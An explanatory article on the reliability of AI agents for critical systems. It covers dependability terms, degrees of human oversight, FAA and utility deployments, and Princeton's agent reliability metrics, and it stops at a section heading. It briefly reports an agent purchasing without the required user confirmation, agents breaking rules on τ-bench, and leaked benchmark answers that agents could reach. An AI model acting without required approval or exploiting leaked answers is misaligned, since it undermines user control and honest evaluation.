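# Whether AI tools are reliable enough for critical systems: dependence, audit and outages

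## From trial use to dependence

AI tools are software products built around models trained on large amounts of data. Many use language models, which respond to instructions with text or code. Companies first used these tools to draft and summarise. Some have since connected them to customer accounts, live software and control rooms, and a few of those connections reach critical systems. A critical system, such as a power grid, air traffic control or bank payments, is one whose failure can injure people, stop an essential service or cause large losses that are hard to reverse. Whether a tool is reliable enough for such work depends partly on how often it makes mistakes and partly on the safeguards that can stop a mistake from causing harm.

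The Census Bureau's survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026 found that 24.6% of US businesses used AI, according to official data charted in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied. Since November 2025 the Bureau has asked about AI in any business function, as the programmer Simon Willison notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), and a firm counts if it used AI at all in the previous two weeks. The figure therefore includes both offices where one person used AI to tidy up an email and companies that would stop trading without it.

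A bank that gives its refund desk to an AI agent is an example of heavier dependence. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Suppose that 10,000 customers a day ask for refunds of disputed card charges or fees. For each request, the agent looks up the transaction, compares it with the bank's rules, and then pays or refuses. It works in production, the live system that real customers depend on, so a mistaken payment moves real money. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system with one or more models inside it. Because the system is compound, a mistake may start in the model, the rules, the account database or the links between them.

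### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms that engineers who build dependable computers use for problems. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of the error.

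At the refund desk, the chain might start when someone loads an old rules file that allows claims for 90 days instead of the bank's 60. The file is a fault, which lies dormant until a customer claims on day 75 and the agent marks the claim as eligible. That mark is an error, still inside the system. If a second check blocks the payment, the error never reaches the customer. If the money goes out, the refund service has failed, and the failure becomes a new fault for any system that depends on the service, such as the ledger that now records a debt the bank never owed.

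Two details of Avižienis and colleagues' scheme matter more for AI than they did for older software. First, a service can fail while following its specification if the specification describes the job badly. For example, a bank might write its refund rules in ordinary English and forget to cover customers who have died. Second, the scheme separates solid faults, which engineers can trigger at will, from elusive ones, which depend on rare combinations of conditions and are hard to reproduce. An agent built on a language model can treat the same request differently on different days, so an engineer who reruns a refund request that the agent got wrong yesterday may well see it handled correctly.

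### Reliability, availability and safety

Availability, reliability and safety are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service is ready to use. Reliability is how dependably the system does what it should over repeated use and under varied conditions. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences.

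Engineers usually quote availability in "nines". Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that each extra nine cuts the permitted downtime by a factor of ten. The yearly downtimes below come from Google's *Availability Table* and assume no planned shutdowns. The last column applies them to the refund desk, assuming its 3.65 million requests a year arrive evenly.

| Availability | Downtime allowed in a year | Refund requests that arrive while the agent is down |
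|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 36,500 |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 3,650 |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 365 |

Google's engineers consider clock time a poor measure for a worldwide service, because some parts may be down while others run. They prefer to count the share of operations that fail, and the last column is closer to that method.

If the agent never goes down but decides 1% of requests wrongly, it has perfect availability but makes 36,500 wrong decisions a year, the same as the number of customers kept waiting at 99% availability. The wrong decisions are worse, because a customer who finds the service down knows it and can come back later, whereas someone has to notice a wrong payment before it can be corrected. Avižienis and colleagues count any period of incorrect service as an outage, even if the machines are running. In everyday use, the word means that a service has stopped, and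 a dashboard that tracks only stoppages would show no problem at the refund desk.

Safety is separate from availability and accuracy. An agent that refuses every claim is always available and will never empty the bank's accounts, but it is useless. An agent that handles 10,000 claims a day and gets 99.99% of them right still makes about one mistake daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the mistake is a $5 overpayment or somebody's savings sent to a stranger. High capability doesn't guarantee any of these qualities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

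Higher availability is not always worth the cost. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of AAS, a US air traffic control project whose first specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 relaxed that to five minutes. They classify an unjustifiably strict requirement as a fault because it raises development costs and can make the project fail.

### Four degrees of reliance

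Scales for sharing work between people and machines are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles at a distance; the levels of driving automation are a later relative. For organisations deciding how far to rely on an AI tool, four degrees are enough:

1. The tool advises. A clerk handles the refund and may ask the tool what the rules say.
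2. The tool drafts and a person approves. The agent prepares each decision, and no money moves until a clerk accepts it.
3. The tool acts and a person can stop it. The agent pays and refuses by itself while a supervisor watches and can halt it.
4. The tool acts unattended. Nobody watches in real time, and the bank learns of mistakes from complaints or from later checks of the books.

The published scales divide the levels slightly differently. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of criteria for assessing AI, also has four levels, from pure assistance to "human-out-of-the-loop". Feng and colleagues have five, each named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Their approver level is a hybrid, because the agent asks for approval only in risky situations specified beforehand. Many real arrangements would work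 this way. The bank could let its agent pay claims under $50 unattended and send everything larger to a clerk, so that one agent works at two degrees.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a modest one run alone on a narrow, simple task. This seems right, but the software also has to follow that decision in practice. Rabanser and colleagues cite, among other incidents, a purchase that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made without the user's confirmation, even though it was designed to require it.

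The degree of reliance decides how much harm a given error rate does. Let $N$ be the number of requests a day, $e$ the share the tool gets wrong, and $c$ the share of those mistakes that someone catches before money moves. The number of wrong settlements a day is then

$$W = N \times e \times (1 - c).$$

A tool that handles 10,000 requests a day with a 1% error rate makes 100 mistakes a day, whether it advises, drafts or acts unattended. If it only advises or drafts, and clerks catch nine in ten of its mistakes, 10 wrong settlements get through each day. If it acts unattended, all 100 get through. To do as well without the clerks, it would need an error rate of 0.1%. The nine-in-ten catch rate is an assumption, and an optimistic one if tired clerks approve whatever the screen shows them.

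Average error rates also hide periods when many errors occur together. Suppose someone loads the old rules file and every decision after that is wrong. At about 417 requests an hour, a supervisor who notices and stops the agent within an hour has up to 417 bad settlements to correct. If the fault starts on Friday evening and nobody checks until Sunday evening, there are about 20,000. Being able to stop the agent limits a run of mistakes, but it does little about isolated ones, because each payment has gone out before anyone sees it.

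A bank may let an agent go beyond drafts, despite the risks, because it has to pay clerks to approve them. If each approval takes one minute, 10,000 drafts a day take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. An organisation that bought an agent to save labour will want to cut that cost, either by letting the agent act alone or by having the clerks approve faster.

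### Deployments in air traffic and power

The largest recent example is SMART, an air traffic system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using over Washington, DC, on 21 September 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and weather disruption. The agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, describes its output as recommendations, so SMART belongs at the first degree, where a system advises.

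Seven weeks later the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centers, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. Lawmakers had sought a pause in the Washington-area rollout, as Pope reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (2026), and Ryan mentions congressional concerns about testing and oversight in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). By then the $875 million system had helped reroute only 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). That is between three and four flights a day. These figures are decent evidence that some of the advice is useful, but they don't show how often SMART recommended something that a manager had to reject, which matters more for deciding how far to trust it.

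Electricity companies have moved more cautiously. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* covers several such stories, including a partnership between Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, and Google on AI-driven forecasting. A forecast or a ranked list of repairs changes nothing on the grid until someone schedules a power station or sends out a crew, so these uses also count as advice, unless a company feeds the forecast straight into its scheduling software. PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid across much of the eastern United States, was at an earlier stage. In October 2026 it held a first summit on how it might apply AI, which its strategy chief describes in *First GridAdvance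 Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026).

An organisation can depend on an AI tool that only gives advice. The degrees of reliance describe who acts, while dependence concerns what happens to the organisation when the tool is wrong or missing. A control room, for example, can depend heavily on a forecasting tool that cannot operate any equipment. A Utility Dive headline says a New York audit of utilities' AI use cited risk in a "growing dependency".

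### What changes when a trial becomes a dependency

Avižienis and colleagues define the dependence of one system on another as the extent to which the second system's dependability affects the first's. It ranges from none to total, where any failure of the second system causes the first to fail. They define trust as accepted dependence, and add that the acceptance may be explicit, even written into a contract, or "only implicit, even unthinking". A trial of an AI tool can easily lead to unthinking acceptance. A bank might pilot an agent that settles refunds, find that it works well and never end the pilot. The clerks who used to settle refunds move to other work, and a year later the bank cannot settle refunds without the agent. As a rough test, a tool is still on trial if the work carries on much as before when the tool is switched off for a day.

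An organisation that means to depend on a tool has to put several things in place that a trial can do without:

- Someone by name owns the tool, with the authority to change it or shut it off. During a trial this is often whoever was keen enough to set it up.
- The model version stays fixed until the owner decides to change it. Avižienis and colleagues treat every modification of a working system as a piece of new development, able to bring in new faults. If the supplier swaps the model overnight, the bank is running an agent it has never tested.
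- The organisation states how much failure it will tolerate, in both frequency and severity. Aviation has a famous example in the FAA's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. The bank's version might be 20 wrong payments a day and none above $1,000. Without a number of this kind, nobody can tell a bad week from a reason to stop.
- The tool leaves records from which an outsider can work out what it did, with which inputs, version and permissions. Few utilities have such records: by the account of one expert whom Wilden quotes, the majority would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions or the reasons for them.
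- There is a fallback, a way for the work to continue without the tool. For the refund desk this means people who still know the rules and have access to the payment system, and enough of them to cope with 417 requests an hour, or else a decision about which customers can wait. Avižienis and colleagues would measure the bank's trust in its agent by how little of this it has provided.
- Staff have a duty to report incidents. In a trial, a wrong refund is a line in somebody's notes. Once customers depend on the agent, the owner and the supplier need to hear about it, and in some sectors the law requires the organisation to tell a regulator as well.

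## How the reliability of AI agents is measured

Developers usually report an agent's performance as the share of test tasks it completed in a single run. Suppose a bank tests its refund agent on 1,000 old requests whose right answers it knows, and the agent settles 900 correctly. Two very different agents could get that score. A patchy agent gets every request about a joint account wrong every time and everything else right, while an erratic agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting any request wrong. The bank can work around the patchy agent's mistakes by sending joint-account requests to a clerk, but it can't do this with the erratic agent because it can't predict which requests the agent will get wrong. Running the same requests again would distinguish the two agents. The patchy agent would repeat its 100 mistakes, while the erratic agent would make about 100, mostly on different requests.

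### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures that look alike on the page. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. Its stricter counterpart, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

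At 90% per attempt, the two measures move apart quickly:

| Attempts | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.99999999 | 0.43 |

Both columns describe the same agent. The pass@k column suits work where a failed attempt does little harm and someone can recognise a good one, such as when a programmer has an agent write eight versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests. A refund agent moves money on its first attempt, so pass^k is the relevant measure for the bank. The agent would need a 98.7% chance of settling each claim correctly to have a 90% chance of settling eight similar claims correctly in a row.

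The figure of 0.43 holds only if failures are spread evenly over the tasks, as the erratic agent's are. The patchy agent has a pass^8 of 0.90 because it always succeeds at the tasks it can do. An agent with 90% accuracy can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90, and readers cannot tell where it falls in that range from its accuracy alone.

### Four dimensions and two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the most thorough attempt so far to measure the reliability of AI agents. They surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control judge their equipment, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions get worse. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety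 is how bad its failures are. They split these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The metrics don't cover deliberate attacks or availability, which depends on the servers rather than the agent's behaviour.

Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for AI agents, because the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive or what its operating conditions are. They offer their metrics as a working substitute, so a reliability score of 0.87 does not mean that an agent will probably handle 87 out of 100 refunds correctly.

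The 15 models in their final paper, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dates from March 2024 and the newest from May 2026. Each model worked through two benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The agent's answer must match the stored one exactly.
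- τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state.

The airline part of τ-bench had 50 tasks, but an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of them, so the Princeton group kept the other 26. The errors had distorted predictability and safety scores as well as accuracy. For example, an agent looks overconfident if it solves a task and says it is confident, but a wrong answer key marks it as failed. On the 26 remaining tasks, predictability and safety scores rose for almost every model.

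Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results website, describes a different problem with GAIA. Agents could reach the answers in three ways: a file in their working directory contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were available online. The group closed all three routes for the final version.

The researchers ran each model on every task five times. Where possible, they turned off deliberate randomness in the model's word choice by setting its temperature to zero, but outcomes still varied between runs. They also ran the models with reworded instructions, broken tools and rearranged data.

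### Consistency

For each task $t$, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs that succeeded, $p_t$. Outcome consistency is then an average over all $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 1/4, when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. With five runs, a task can earn only three scores:

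| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, $p$ is 0.8, so $2p - 1$ is 0.6 and one differing result has lowered the score from 1 to 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1 because the metric is meant to separate consistency from ability, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate of the 15 agents answered 12.9% of questions correctly and the most accurate answered 79.2%, but both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency.

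An earlier preprint of the paper calculated this metric incorrectly. According to Princeton, the original formula overestimated how much results varied between runs, which produced a negative score whenever the runs disagreed, and the software rounded negative scores up to zero. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. The preprint's figures therefore make agents look less consistent than they were.

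The corrected formula gives slightly high scores when used as a forecast. An agent that tossed a fair coin on every task should score 0, but its expected score with five tosses per task is 0.2, because the tosses sometimes agree by luck. Princeton deliberately chose this version to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate a wider population. A bank cares mostly about future runs, so it should adjust these scores down a little.

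Even so, the scores are modest, ranging from 0.58 to 0.84 on GAIA. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 0.60 there and 0.83 on τ-bench. An agent would get 0.60 if, for example, three tasks in eight came out the same way every time and the other five each split four to one. Smaller models often equalled or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to go about a task, so their runs differ more.

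An agent can also reach the same result by different routes on different runs. The researchers call these routes trajectories, and compare them by how often the agent took each type of action and by the order in which it took them. Suppose the refund agent looks up the transaction, reads the rules and pays, but on the next run reads the rules before looking up the transaction. The two runs score 1 for their mix of actions, which is identical, but only 1/3 for order, because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits. Real agents also chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order, which makes their work harder to review or undo.

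The last component of consistency is resource use. For each resource, such as time or money, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They average these ratios and take $e$ to the power of minus that average, so a typical variation of 25% gives a score of 0.78. Resource use varied widely, especially on GAIA. The overall consistency score gives outcomes, trajectories and resources equal weight. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will want to drop a component. For example, a bank may not mind which record its agent opens first, and a brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

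### Robustness

Each robustness metric is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\ 1\right)$$

Rabanser and colleagues made each tool call fail with a probability of 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections. They also changed the environment, for instance by renaming database fields or switching times from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock. Finally, they had another model, GPT-4o, reword each instruction five times as real users might write it, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences.

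Most models coped well with faults and rearranged data, scoring close to 1. But the fault test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so if the experiments ran as written, the agent had to deal with a fault on only about 2% of its calls. A task with ten calls would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of containing at least one such fault. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent could work through several hours of faults at a supplier.

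Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Scores on GAIA range from 0.66 to 1.00, so the worst-affected agent lost a third of its accuracy when the question was rephrased. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks: an airline database permits only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, but on the open web it can lead to an entirely different search. By that reasoning, a refund desk with a short list of permitted actions should be among the easier places to use an agent.

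### Predictability

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. Three metrics compare those ratings with the results.

- Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. The researchers group tasks by confidence and subtract the average gap between confidence and success rate from 1.
- Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The researchers pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher rating; 0.5 is no better than guessing.
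- The Brier score combines the two. With $c_i$ as the confidence on task $i$ and $y_i$ as 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is

$$P_{\text{brier}} = 1 - \frac{(c_1 - y_1)^2 + (c_2 - y_2)^2 + \dots + (c_T - y_T)^2}{T}.$$

Calibration alone isn't enough to show how useful an agent's confidence is. Suppose two agents at the refund desk are each right on 900 of 1,000 requests. One reports 90% confidence every time. The other reports 100% on 800 requests, all of which it gets right, and 50% on the remaining 200, of which it gets half right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second agent's confidence helps the bank find mistakes. The bank could send that agent's 200 doubtful requests to clerks, and these would include all 100 of its mistakes. The agents' discrimination scores are far apart, at 0.5 and 0.94, but their Brier scores differ only slightly, at 0.91 and 0.95.

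The overall predictability score uses only the Brier score, so it can hide an agent's inability to tell its successes from its failures. The metrics are supposed to be independent of accuracy, but this one isn't quite, because it rises as accuracy does. An agent that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, and one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91, though neither can tell when it has failed.

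Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the lowest discrimination score of all 15, at 0.57. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether accuracy would rise if agents could decline the tasks they were least confident about. Accuracy hardly rose for most models, though it rose modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Having agents complete the tasks they were confident about and hand off the rest would therefore have worked poorly with most of these models.

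The researchers relied on self-assessment because the companies that sell the leading models do not expose the internal signals that other methods need. A bank buying the same models would face the same restriction.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the breach is. If $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks with no violation, and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity of the violations that do occur, then

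$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}}).$$

On τ-bench, the rules forbid actions such as skipping identity checks, making changes the customer didn't ask for and refunding the wrong amount. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averages hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in safety as enough reason to stop. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page shows that the agent broke a rule on 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 per violation. Multiplying the two gives 0.038, and subtracting the product from 1 gives a safety score of 0.96. Including that score in the average would raise GPT-5.5's overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90, even though the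 agent broke a rule on about one task in 16.

The severity scale also gives the worst possible act only four times the weight of a minor error, so four trivial refund errors count as much as one deleted database. A bank would want to replace those weights with its own costs.

The most capable models broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, an error in the refund desk's central task. GPT-4o, again used as the judge, made all these decisions by reading records of what the agents had done. It is older than most of the models it judged and may have missed some subtle breaches.

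### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

The small overall gain in reliability was uneven. Over two years of new models, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability made moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Two OpenAI models released less than five months apart show the mixture. The τ-bench figures come from the GPT-5.5 page and from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page:

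| Measure on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 94.9% | 93.6% |

The error rate fell by about half, while the shortfall in outcome consistency fell by only a sixth. Calibration and discrimination improved a good deal. The slight rise in broken rules may be due to chance, since it is based on only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5 is weaker on GAIA, where Princeton's *Agent* page lists its accuracy as 62.8% and its overall reliability as 0.79. Princeton reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

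Reliability lags accuracy partly because of how the two are scored. The weakest agent on Princeton's combined leaderboard has an accuracy of 16.7% but a reliability score of 0.69, because even an inaccurate agent can behave consistently and tolerate faults. Reliability therefore had much less room to rise, which makes its line on a chart look flatter. It is fairer to compare how far each score has closed the gap to a perfect one. The most reliable agent has an accuracy of 74.6% and a reliability of 0.87, so its gap is 70% smaller than the weakest agent's in accuracy and 58% smaller in reliability. Reliability still lags by this measure, but not dramatically. The evidence that it is hard to improve comes from two of the metrics, outcome consistency and discrimination, rather than from the overall score.

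### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Evidence on newer models comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of questions that most people would find trivial. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

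The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They reached 100% when any success within a family of prompts counted. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

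These percentages don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions partly for how surprising it would be if a leading model failed them. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than it did with text and symbols. These failures are therefore less of a concern for an agent that reads typed refund requests than for one that reads photographed receipts. The benchmark also tests models that answer questions, not agents that take a series of actions, so one mistake can't lead to another.

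### Whether capability will deliver reliability by itself

If accuracy keeps rising, separate work on reliability may turn out to be unnecessary. This view has some mathematical support. An agent with an average accuracy of $a$ cannot have a true outcome consistency below $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum rises from 0 at 50% accuracy to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, because an agent that almost never fails gives the same outcome on almost every run.

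Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep devising harder benchmarks as models improve, so the leading agents will still fail often enough for the pattern of failures to matter. Until agents are nearly perfect, one can fail on the same tasks every time while another with equal accuracy fails unpredictably, and only the first agent's owner knows what to fix.

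In *New Paper*, an essay for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think an agent doing high-stakes work unattended would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before it stopped mattering how it fails. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. At the refund desk, 99.9% accuracy would mean ten mistakes a day, and 99.999% would mean one every ten days.

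The essay acknowledges ways it could be wrong. The choice of metrics involves judgement, although the list was settled before the experiments so that the results could not influence it. Reliability has improved slowly compared with accuracy, but that may still be fast: if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within about three years. The essay instead expects the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. On that assumption, going from GPT-5.5's 20% failure rate on τ-bench to 0.1% would take a little over two such steps. The disagreement is then about how long each step takes, which two years of results on two benchmarks can't settle.

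The results from Kelly and colleagues partly support the optimists. Nearly all of the 12 representative models could solve almost every family of questions at least once, with scores from 98.5% to 100%, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The best and worst models therefore differed on these easy questions almost entirely in consistency, and the most accurate models were much more consistent. The Princeton data support the optimists on calibration, on following rules and partly on robustness, all of which tended to improve with capability. They support the sceptics on consistency in longer tasks and on an agent's ability to flag its own mistakes.

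More capable AI agents seem to be more reliable, but the improvement is uneven and not yet enough for unattended work in a critical system. An organisation that switches to a more capable model can reasonably hope for fewer errors, but has no grounds to assume that the remaining ones will be easier to find.

### Limits of the measurements

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are few even for testing customer service. Detecting failures that happen once in a thousand requests would take far larger tests. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold on each benchmark. A scaffold is the program that connects a model to its tools and controls what the model sees at each step, and a different one could change the results substantially. The researchers had not yet tested scaffolds that many programmers use daily, such as Anthropic's Claude Code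 and OpenAI's Codex.

The test settings may also make the agents look more reliable than they are. The tests used a temperature of zero, which removes one source of variation, and a company that raises the temperature to get better answers could get less consistent ones. The altered conditions left out some common major changes, such as a new version of a supplier's interface or a new database structure. Each task also started fresh, whereas errors can accumulate over a long working session.

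Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could tune an agent to score well on these metrics without fixing its underlying faults, which would make the scores less useful. They also warn that a good score is necessary for deployment but not sufficient.

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues advise organisations to build tests from their own data and set thresholds that an agent must meet before it goes live. The refund desk could do this cheaply by taking 500 past requests, running each one five times in the customer's words and five times reworded, and counting how many got the same outcome all ten times. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever the model, the rules or the database changed, because the old scores would be for a system it no longer runs.

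## How much evidence a reliability claim needs

A test on 500 past requests would expose an agent that often contradicts itself, but it can't show that mistakes are rare. Even if the agent handled all 500 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 60 wrong refunds a day. Critical systems need much lower error rates, and making the permitted rate ten times lower requires about ten times as much evidence.

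### How small error rates add up

An agent rarely finishes a job in one step. If each step succeeds independently with probability $q$, a job of $k$ steps succeeds with probability $q^k$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails almost two-thirds of 100-step jobs if any uncorrected error ruins the job. If it notices and repairs half its errors, it in effect gets 99.5% of its steps right and finishes 61% of those jobs instead of 37%. To finish 99.9% of them, it could leave only about one error uncorrected in every 100,000 steps.

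The number of errors also grows with volume. The refund agent's ten mistakes a day at 99.9% accuracy become 3,650 a year. The same multiplication across a fleet makes aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours look reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. If one system on each aircraft just meets the target, there is about a one-in-ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft is likely to carry many such systems.

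### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The rule of three comes from finding the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. An agent with a failure rate above $3/n$ would produce a clean run less than one time in 20, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$.

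| Claim about the refund agent | Correct decisions needed, with no failures | Time for that many requests to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong less than once in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes |
| Wrong less than once in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| Wrong less than once in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| Wrong less than once in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300 days |

Requests arrive quickly, but someone has to work out the right answer to each one independently of the agent. At five minutes a request, 30,000 of them take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. One failure during the test raises the number of requests needed from 30,000 to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

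Good agents can also easily fail the test. An agent that is wrong exactly once in 10,000 requests on average has only a 5% chance of handling 30,000 without a mistake. To have a 90% chance of passing, it could be wrong only about once in 285,000. A bank that wants to prove a modest claim therefore needs an agent that is much more reliable than the claim states.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, they calculate that after a time $t_0$ without failure, the chance of a further time $t$ without failure is

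$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

The observer should therefore give only even odds that the system will last as long again. After 30,000 correct refunds, it has an even chance of handling the next three days of requests without an error, and a nine in ten chance for only the next eight hours. Someone with good prior reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a system for a thousand hours can believe it has an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed that before the test.

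### Where testing runs out

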